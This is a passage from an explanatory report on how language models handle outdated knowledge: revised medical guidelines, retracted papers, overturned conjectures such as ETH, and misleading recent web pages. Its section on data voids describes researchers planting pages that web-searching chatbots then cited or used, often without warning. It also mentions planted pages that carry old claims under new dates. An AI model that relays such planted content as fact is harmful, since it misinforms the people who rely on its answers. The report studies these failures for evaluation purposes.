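where each r is the share of questions with a given label on which the model chose that label. If a model ignores the question, the three shares add up to 1 on average, whichever label it prefers, and R is 33.3%. Averaged over the eight models, the published recall figures come to 37.6% when the outdated labels count as correct and 35.1% when the latest labels do. Six of the eight matched the old conclusions better than the new ones. The models do seem to lean towards older conclusions, but they knew little about what Cochrane had concluded at any date.

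The models' explanations are more convincing evidence that they rely on outdated research. One question was whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Cochrane's reviewers strongly supported the treatment in 2014, but in 2023 they called for more large, high-quality trials. Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited "a Cochrane review from 2014". Vladika and colleagues read many of the explanations and report that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong label, though they don't give a count.

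Not all of the paper's examples are stale answers. Llama 3.3 advised against routine malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease in areas where malaria is common. The paper describes this advice as outdated, but it matched neither Cochrane's 2006 review, which found very little evidence, nor its 2019 review, which supported the drugs.

### Questions that name the guideline

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test called TempoMed-Bench from guidelines that medical societies had revised. They used one language model to find recommendations that differed between two versions of a guideline and another to check them, then turned 721 of the differences into exam-style questions about a patient. Each question has five options: the new advice, the old advice, two plausible alternatives found in neither version, and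 "I do not know".

| Model | New advice | Old advice | Either alternative | "I do not know" or unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The two alternatives make it possible to distinguish outdated answers from ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 chose the old advice about ten times as often as the average alternative. This may be partly because the old advice is more similar to the new advice than the alternatives are, so even a model that knew neither version would be more likely to choose it. But the difference seems too large to explain by random guessing.

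GPT-4o scored low mostly because it often abstained. When it chose one of the four treatment options, it picked the new advice 83% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 did. By abstaining, it probably avoided some outdated answers, but it also withheld many correct ones.

The questions are easier than those of a typical patient, who wouldn't name the medical society or the year of its guideline. The options may also give the answer away. In a published question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the correct option is by far the longest.

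Accuracy fell gradually as the newest guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data, the exposure explanation given earlier. Guidelines also tend to follow the evidence, so a model that wasn't trained on a 2025 guideline may have been trained on reports of the trials behind it, and can sometimes infer what the new advice is likely to be. A model's published cutoff is therefore a poor predictor of which recommendations it will get right.

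### The same patient under an older guideline

Doctors sometimes need the old advice, for instance to understand a colleague's decision from several years ago. To test whether models could give it, Guan and colleagues asked the same questions but added the year of the older guideline.

One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she was not obese because her BMI was below the threshold of 25. Under the society's 2024 guideline, a doctor can use her waist measurement to confirm excess fat and diagnose clinical obesity. Both versions of the question describe the same patient, so the correct diagnosis depends only on the year.

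GPT-5 was right on 79.7% of the questions about new guidelines but 37.7% of those about old ones. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 78.1% and 27.4%. (The figures for new guidelines are higher than those in the table, apparently because they leave out unusable and "I do not know" responses. Removing those from the table's figures gives 79.8% and 78.1%.)

In another experiment, the researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked whether the old and new statements were correct in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew when the guidance changed would accept the old statement until the revision and the new one from then on. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right point in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed no consistent pattern. So a model can know the new recommendation without knowing when it took effect. Adding a date to a medical question may help less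 than it did with questions about office-holders, where a date often led to the newer name.

### What search agents add

Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to two sets of research tools. ToolUniverse lets a model search medical databases and the web, and Biomni is an agent that can carry out biomedical research tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

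| Model and tools | New guidelines | Old guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.2 | +5.9 |

The largest gain, 14.1 points, was on the old guidelines, where GPT-5 had the most room to improve. On current advice, the tools raised accuracy by at most 5.6 points and sometimes lowered it.

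Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave a wrong answer about follow-up after treatment for a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the gut. The search had found the correct Spanish guideline from 2022, along with other pages on the disease. The team blames conflicts among the retrieved pages, which would make this a case of the distraction described earlier. But one of the tools returned only the guideline's abstract, which doesn't give a follow-up schedule, so missing text may also have contributed.

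### Giving the model the new guidance

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, removed the need to search. Starting from Guan and colleagues' collection of guidelines, they had GPT-5 extract and verify 1,709 revised recommendations for a test called ChronoEvo. In the main experiment, a model reads the old recommendation, its year and the relevant evidence from the new guideline. It then has to write an updated recommendation. GPT-5 marks the result on three yes-or-no questions:

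1. Does the answer reflect the direction or meaning of the change? (recognition)
2. Is it clinically consistent with the new recommendation? (clinical correctness)
3. Does it include every clinically important part of the change? (full incorporation)

A revision from TempoMed-Bench shows how the scores can differ. After chemotherapy or radiotherapy for rectal cancer, some patients have a clinical complete response, meaning doctors can find no remaining tumour. "Watch and wait" means monitoring these patients closely instead of performing the planned operation. In 2021 three Spanish cancer groups reserved this approach for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025 they advised doctors to present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because its results were comparable to those of surgery.

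The answers in this table are invented, and the marks follow Zeng and colleagues' definitions.

| Possible answer | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep watch and wait for clinical trials and selected patients. | No | No | No |
| Offer watch and wait to patients whose tumour has shrunk. | Yes | No | No |
| Offer watch and wait as an option after a complete response to treatment. | Yes | Probably | No |
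| Offer watch and wait as an option after a well-documented complete response to treatment before surgery, because results are comparable to surgery. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer about a shrunken tumour shows why recognising a change in guidance is not enough. It reflects the move towards watch and wait but extends the option to patients who still have cancer, for whom delaying surgery could be dangerous. The next answer is much better, though it omits the requirement that doctors document the tumour's response to treatment well.

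All 14 models in the study scored much higher on recognition than on full incorporation. These are some of the results:

| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

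OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested, but about one in twelve of its recommendations was clinically wrong even though it had the new evidence. GPT-5 extracted the revisions and marked the answers, so the results may be biased towards OpenAI's models. MedGemma, which was trained on medical text, still showed a gap between recognising new evidence and fully incorporating it.

### Leaving out the new or keeping the old?

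Zeng and colleagues studied the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small model, in most detail. With the new guidance in its context, the model kept superseded advice in only 5.9% of its answers, but failed to incorporate the whole revision in 41.5%. Its common errors included leaving out qualifiers such as "well-documented", applying the advice to the wrong patients and making the advice sound more or less certain than it was.

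Qwen3-4B kept old advice in 3.0% of cases where the new guideline added a recommendation, but in about 11% of cases where it changed the strength of a recommendation or widened the group of patients covered. In the last two kinds of revision, much of the old wording is still right, so the model has to change one part and keep the rest. When one recommendation replaced another, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated 41.1%.

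The researchers also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old advice. The share of answers that kept old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the model's main difficulty had been choosing between the old advice and the new evidence, the instruction should have helped more.

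The test itself may cause part of the difficulty, because it calls for a direct and concise recommendation but gives full marks only if every important part is included. The models had more trouble incorporating longer recommendations fully, which would make sense if they were shortening them. A user who asked for more detail might get some of the missing conditions, but the test doesn't measure how many.

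Two doctors then marked 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's marks. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% incorporated the revision fully. GPT-5 marked slightly more of the same answers, 57.3%, as fully incorporating it. Of the 144 answers the doctors considered incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable. Full incorporation is therefore too strict a measure of dangerous advice, although omissions often matter.

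The 300 answers included 50 extra cases from selected types of revision, 20 of them replacements, so the percentages don't apply to the whole test. The doctors were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, and many of the guidelines must have been outside their specialties. ChronoEvo gives the model the right passage from the right guideline, which a real search may not find.

### Agreeing with both versions

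A model can endorse new medical advice and still accept the old advice it contradicts. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with ConflictMedQA (called DriftMedQA in an earlier version of the paper). They took 195 recommendations from current guidelines on HIV and diabetes and wrote a contradictory version of each to stand in for outdated advice. They used language models to place the recommendations in 4,290 patient scenarios. Some scenarios included details about a patient's social circumstances or a misleading cue, such as the patient's self-diagnosis.

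GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the "outdated" advice only 39.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 27.8%. The researchers had invented the outdated versions, so these results aren't evidence that the models remembered old guidelines. A tendency to agree with any plausible medical statement would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o could distinguish the two kinds of advice to some extent, since it accepted the altered advice less often (about 60% of the time) than the current advice.

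Wu and colleagues found that Ministral-8B had the best rejection rate for outdated advice, 80%. The overall score appears to be the average of the endorsement and rejection rates, and Ministral-8B was not among the top three models, whose lowest score was 60%, so it must have endorsed less than about 40% of the current advice. Because it disagreed with most statements, true or false, its high rejection rate doesn't show that it knew the guidelines best. When a user asks "Is this still the right treatment?", the answer may depend as much on a model's tendency to agree or disagree as on its medical knowledge.

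### When official bodies disagree

In all of these tests, a newer recommendation from the same body counts as replacing the older one. That assumption is usually reasonable, but official bodies sometimes disagree with each other.

ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome, is a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. In 2021 the British body NICE advised against treating it with programmes of steadily increasing exercise. It accepted cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, as a way to manage symptoms but not as a cure. In 2023 IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, viewed both therapies more favourably. The two bodies differed because they judged the same trial data differently.

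A doctor in Manchester works under NICE's guidance even though IQWiG published later, so a model that always followed the latest official document would follow the wrong body. In the notation used earlier, A(q, t) is the correct answer to question q at date t. For a question like this one, the answer also depends on the body b whose advice applies, so A(q, t, b) would be better. If a patient doesn't say where they live or whose advice they want, a good answer would name both bodies and explain that they disagree.

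*ARCagent* (2026) describes a system for handling conflicting guidance on ME/CFS. Its developers divided ten sources into 1,706 passages and recorded in advance which ones conflict. When a question touches on a recorded conflict, the software presents both positions with their sources, so the language model doesn't have to detect the disagreement. The system scored 95.3% on 1,200 test questions, 17.5 percentage points above the best specialised medical model. This is not surprising, since the developers wrote both the list of conflicts and the test. Somebody would also have to update the list whenever a medical body changed its guidance.

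Recording conflicts in advance may still be worthwhile, because models are poor at finding them. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) deals with patients who have several illnesses, for whom the recommended treatment for one may clash with the treatment for another. Three models with retrieval, including GPT-5, found only 8% to 18% of such conflicts. GPT-5's F1 score was 0.298. F1 combines precision P (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall R (the share of real conflicts reported):

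F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

With recall of about 18%, an F1 of 0.298 implies a precision of well over 75%. Most of the conflicts GPT-5 reported were therefore real, but it missed more than four out of five actual conflicts. Guidelines may therefore disagree even when a model reports no conflict.

When sources disagree, sometimes only one position is defensible. *HealthContradict* (2025) pairs each of 920 yes-or-no health questions with two contradictory documents, only one of which agrees with the scientific evidence, so a model should choose a side. With ME/CFS, however, presenting one body's view as settled would hide a real dispute. The two situations can look alike in search results, and a model has to judge the evidence, and who issued the advice, to tell them apart.

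### Have out-of-date answers harmed patients?

None of these studies followed patients, so their evidence of harm is indirect. They show that models can give outdated or incomplete advice, but their conclusion that following it could harm someone is an inference.

Wu and colleagues mention the NICE-SUGAR trial, which tested strict blood sugar control in critically ill patients. Earlier evidence had suggested that strict control helped, but the trial found that it increased deaths compared with conventional control. A doctor who followed the old advice after the trial could have put patients at risk, whether the advice came from a textbook or a chatbot.

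*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes how outdated answers could cause harm in cancer care. A model might assign a tumour an outdated stage, which could change whether the patient is eligible for surgery, or recommend a superseded treatment and delay a better one. For example, the US cancer network NCCN now puts prompt radiotherapy or drug treatment first for some invasive thyroid cancers that surgeons can't remove, where a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine used to be routine. The paper presents these errors as possible failures and doesn't report any patients injured by them.

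The chance that an outdated answer injures someone can be written as

P(injury) = P(outdated) × P(followed | outdated) × P(injury | outdated and followed).

The tests provide evidence mainly about P(outdated), and only for their own questions. A pharmacist might stop a wrong prescription, and many outdated answers, such as the cautious one about antibiotics for children, would probably do little damage. But a patient who asks a chatbot at home may have nobody to check the answer. The doctors found that 61 of 144 incomplete answers were clinically wrong, which is the closest these studies come to measuring risk, but this figure counts errors in the answers, not harm to patients. To measure harm directly, researchers would have to follow patients whose care involved a chatbot after a guideline changed, and compare their treatment and health with those of similar patients whose care did not.

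## What goes wrong when scientific results are overturned or retracted?

Medical bodies usually issue new advice to replace the old, but a journal that retracts a paper often puts nothing in its place. To avoid giving an out-of-date answer, a model has to connect a finding with the retraction of the paper that reported it. Tests suggest that models seldom do this. When someone proves or refutes a famous conjecture, the new answer is clear, but other conclusions may depend on the conjecture, and the model has to work out which of them change.

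### Chatbots asked about retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues collected 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got relatively high scores. In Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall says that ChatGPT also reported some retracted findings as true.

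The team had asked about quality, so the model might have learned of a retraction but not mentioned it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked models directly whether papers had been retracted. He gave three open models, without web search, the title and abstract of each of 161 papers from the same set, all retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

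These low figures still reflect some real knowledge. All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses at these rates would have produced fewer than one such match. Given the titles and abstracts of papers that were still valid, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in almost 49,000 answers. But the reasons they gave for retractions were often wrong. For example, Gemma correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but gave data fabrication as a reason, while the concerns in the official notice were about the materials, measurements and data processing.

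The wording of the prompt may have lowered the scores. The models had to answer about each paper "from its title and abstract", and they often justified a "no" by pointing out that this text did not mention a retraction. A model could have stored the retraction and still answered this way. But the papers were unusually well known, which should have made the test easier, so models probably recognise even fewer retractions of obscure papers.

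Chatbots also draw on retracted papers when nobody asks about them by name. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. Since an answer can legitimately discuss a retracted paper as part of a field's history, *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that penalises only unflagged use:

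R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support).

If an AI system cites 40 papers and two of them are retracted but not flagged as such, it scores 38/40, or 0.95. Few papers are retracted, so a system that never checks for retractions would also score close to 1 on most topics. The score is therefore informative mainly on topics that are disputed or have a history of fraud.

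### Why a model can learn the finding without the retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes the retraction notice as a separate document. Copies downloaded earlier don't change. If a model's training data includes one of those copies, the model learns the finding from it and can learn of the retraction only from another text.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often that other text is missing. He searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma collection described earlier, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 115 of a sample of 145 papers (79%), nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. Dolma also includes ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it may still learn of some of these retractions.

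Only 5.4% of passages that cite a paper after its retraction mention the retraction, according to a finding by Hsiao and Schneider cited in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). Under the exposure explanation given earlier, each of the other passages makes the retracted finding a little more familiar to the model. Retractions are easy to find in databases, though. In another of Gracia's samples, the research index OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 papers as retracted. But that flag is in the database record, not the paper's text, so a training collection built from the text alone omits it.

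Models do seem able to use such a flag when it is in the context. Three of the supposedly valid papers in Thelwall's comparison set had actually been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models recognised that they were retracted in eight of nine answers. In a larger test of labels, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected passages side by side for 59 corrections to European Union laws. Without labels, the models picked the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the right one 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made this test easy, and it covered law, not retracted science.

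There are some reasons to be cautious about Gracia's figures. He used one AI model, Claude, for all the readings and judgments, and a law student reviewed only a few examples. His method for matching retracted papers failed its first check, so he measured the method's error rate on 150 new cases and adjusted the estimate. He also co-founded a company that develops related tools.

### Open problems that are no longer open

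The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the result.

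A model whose training data ends before the proof will answer that the hypothesis is open if it responds without consulting outside sources. Even a model trained a few weeks after the proof might give the same answer, because nearly all of its training text on the subject would predate the proof.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) had fallen a month earlier. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each of n variables must be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, all hold. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which needs only

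2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps.

The O allows for a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, and ETH is false. Claude Fable 5.2 had a published cutoff of June 2026, so it was already out of date on ETH when it came out in November, and it was out of date on the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks.

The constant rate of change assumed earlier for medical reviews doesn't fit this period. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in one night in October. Some answers changed more than once. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best known value of ω. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind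 reached 2.37117 in August 2026, OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, and OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 was optimal. A model trained on text up to October could give the right number but wrongly describe it as a record that somebody might beat.

The date of a web page can also mislead. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch printed a text he had written two years before. It describes ETH and two other assumptions about how hard certain problems are as widely believed, but by November 2026 all three were known to be false. Gasarch clearly marks where the old text begins and ends. But retrieval software often copies only part of a page into the model's context, and a passage from the middle of the old text would be dated 1 November 2026 and still present ETH as widely believed.

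### When an assumption fails

Researchers have proved many results of the form "if H, then C", where H is an unproved hypothesis. Proving H makes every such C a theorem. For example, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most a constant times √x · log x, so a proof of the hypothesis would also establish that limit. If H is refuted, "if H, then C" remains true but no longer gives any reason to believe C, though C could still be true for another reason.

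Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, examined what happens to the hundreds or more results that assumed ETH. One concerns Planar Hamiltonian Cycle, which asks whether a road map with N junctions and no bridges has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. The old argument went like this:

1. Any 3-SAT puzzle of size s (its variables plus its conditions) can be turned into a road map with about s² junctions. The map has a round trip exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
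2. Suppose an algorithm solved such maps in 2^(o(√N)) steps, where o(√N) means an exponent that becomes negligible compared with √N. Since √N is about s, it would solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(s)) steps.
3. ETH rules that out, so no such algorithm for maps exists.

The third step now fails, so ETH no longer supports the conclusion. But the refutation doesn't provide a faster algorithm for maps. Brunner and colleagues repair the argument with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), a weaker assumption from 1990. They show that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to refute SH. If an algorithm solved maps in 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) steps, then substituting N = s² would give 2^(s^(1−2ε)) steps for 3-SAT, which SH rules out. So a model should now replace "no algorithm needs only 2^(o(√N)) steps, assuming ETH" with the slightly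 weaker "no algorithm needs only 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0, assuming SH".

Other conclusions need different corrections:

| Statement in older text | Status after October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ETH is unrefuted | False |
| Independent Set takes exponential time | False |
| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle can't be solved in 2^(o(√N)) steps | No longer supported by ETH, but a slightly weaker limit follows from SH |
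| Finding k mutually linked points among n takes about n^k steps | No longer supported by ETH, but a similar limit follows from another hypothesis |
| The best known Traveling Salesman algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps | Still true |
| P versus NP is open | Still true |

Independent Set is the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no links between them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that this problem can be translated into 3-SAT efficiently enough for the new algorithm to solve it in less than exponential time. But several similar problems, in which the chosen points must be connected, have no known translation that is efficient enough. The natural one needs about n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithm to help. A language model that extended the result to every problem resembling Independent Set would therefore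 be making a new mistake.

Stefan Szeider proposed the hypothesis behind the fourth row, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes how this hypothesis recovers limits that SH can't. Molter proves seven limits from another assumption, so no single substitute for ETH restores every result.

Practical advice about 3-SAT should hardly change. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, which no computer could store. A model would mislead an engineer who asked for help with a scheduling problem if it answered that exponential difficulty was no longer a concern.

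### Ripple effects

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights call these knock-on changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether an edit to one fact also updates the facts that depend on it. Leading editing methods often failed to make these related changes consistently. An edit that marked ETH as false might likewise leave the old claim about Independent Set in place.

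*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) links the problem to gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights to make a statement more likely. When two facts have similar gradients, changing one tends to change the other. But a fact and its logical consequences don't necessarily have similar gradients, so an edit can leave a consequence out of date or alter an unrelated fact. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

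These experiments are only a rough guide to mathematics. RippleEdits uses facts from Wikidata and follows consequences for at most two steps, such as from a person to a relative. Finding the consequences of ETH's refutation takes new proofs, and specialists were still publishing them in November. There is also much less measured evidence than in medicine, where MedChangeQA, TempoMed-Bench and ChronoEvo each cover hundreds of revised conclusions. The expectation that older models will give stale answers about the 2026 results in mathematics is inferred from their training dates and from logic rather than measured.

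The ripple problem could also affect retrieval. A student who asks how fast a computer can solve Planar Hamiltonian Cycle has no reason to mention ETH, so the search may return a textbook chapter with the old limit and no page about the refutation. The retrieved text would then contain no conflict, so the model would have to identify that the chapter's conclusion depends on ETH and check whether ETH still stands.

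## When is the newer source the wrong one?

Web search can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a false one, for example when it reads a mistaken report that the prime minister has resigned. If the model repeats the report, its answer isn't stale, because the claim was never true, and it isn't a hallucination, because a document in the context supports the claim.

### How a recent page can be wrong

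Even careful outlets publish mistakes when they hurry. On 28 June 2012, CNN and Fox News reported that the US Supreme Court had struck down the legal requirement to buy health insurance. The court had upheld it, and both channels corrected themselves within minutes.

In science the correction can take weeks. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, claiming that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and by mid-August they had found more ordinary explanations for it. During those weeks, a model trained before the preprint appeared would have been right if it answered that nobody had made such a material.

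Old material can also reappear under a new date. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, measured how much a date alone influences a model. They asked four open models which of two passages was more relevant to a question, using pairs that human judges had rated equal. Then they put a 1980 date on the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date on the other, and asked again. The added dates reversed up to 25% of the choices on average.

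In a second experiment, seven models ranked 100 passages with invented dates from 1926 to 2025. With these dates added, the top ten passages were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, a small shift in a 100-year range. These models are now old. Choosing the newer of two equally good passages is often sensible, but publishers can change a date without changing the text. The planted pages that misled models in the test by Hu and colleagues included old claims with new dates.

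### Recency and reliability

How far a model should trust a new report depends on how likely the event was beforehand and how often the source makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a country's leader left office this week. (Britain's five departures in ten years come close to this rate.) Let p be that prior chance, r the chance that a source reports a real departure, and f the chance that it reports one when none has happened. By Bayes' rule,

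P(left | report) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

If r is 95%, then over 10,000 such weeks the leader leaves in 100, and the source reports 95 of those departures. In the other 9,900 weeks, a careful source with an f of 0.2% publishes about 20 false reports, so 95 of its 115 reports, or 83%, are true. A careless source with an f of 5% publishes 495 false reports, so only 95 of its 590 reports, or 16%, are true.

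This calculation doesn't use publication dates, so it would hold even if both sources had published this morning. Recency affects p, the prior chance of a departure. If the last reliable page naming the leader is a year old, the leader has had 52 weeks in which to leave, so p is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. The table applies the same formula to different gaps, keeping r and f fixed.

| Age of the last reliable page | Chance the leader has left, before any report | After a careful source's report | After a careless source's report |
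| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| 4 weeks | 4% | 95% | 44% |
| 52 weeks | 41% | 99.7% | 93% |

A model should therefore rely on even the careless source if its only alternative is year-old training data, but not if its search has also returned a reliable page from last week.

More reports help only if they are independent. Two careless sources that each investigated the story would raise the probability of a departure from 1% to 78%, but only to 16% if one copied the other, the same as for a single report. If a search covers 20 careless sites that make mistakes independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrongly announces a departure in a given week. A model that always accepts the latest report of a change would then be wrong most of the time.

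### Subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered

Breaking news often creates a data void, a subject on which the web holds little or no reliable information. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official account, and people who searched for the town's name found them.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 56 subjects of this kind. The researchers planted one page on each subject, and 31% of the responses cited the page or used its content. Only 26.8% of those responses carried a warning, so about 22% of all responses included the content without one. Sceptical wording in the question helped only slightly.

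The same pattern appears with real propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots about claims spread by a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Of the 416 answers, 34 cited those sites, nearly all in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not reported. Most of those 34 treated the claims as unverified or disputed. The researchers conclude that the main problem is a lack of reliable pages, rather than Russia's success in flooding the web.

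### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests how chatbots respond to falsehoods in the news. Its *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses and gave no real answer in 31%. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that in August 2025 they repeated false claims in 35% of responses and always gave an answer.

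NewsGuard attributes the rise to a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots used to decline many news questions, often because of their training cutoffs. Once they could search the web, they answered them but treated unreliable sites as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that developers had updated the chatbots to decline less often. The audits can't separate the effects of these two changes, or show how much the newer models contributed.

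Correct answers also became more common. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that the combined share of false answers and refusals had fallen from 49% to 35%, so the chatbots debunked 65% of the claims, up from 51%.

The 35% is not an error rate for ordinary news questions. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the company chooses ten false claims for each audit and writes three prompts about each, or 30 per chatbot. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates somebody trying to produce misinformation. If a chatbot repeats the claim with only a note of caution, NewsGuard still counts the response as misinformation.

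The claims also change from one audit to the next, and some are harder to check than others. In the June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) found that the most widely repeated claim was a story about a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly into Iran during Iran's war with Israel. The table adds that audit and three others: the first one NewsGuard published, for July 2024; its *November 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024); and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes non-responses.

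| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The share of false responses nearly doubled from August to August but fell by a third from July to July. Refusals clearly became rarer. Among the answers the chatbots did give, the false share rose and fell without a clear trend, as one would expect if each month's ten new claims caused much of the variation. The overall false share for 11 chatbots was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

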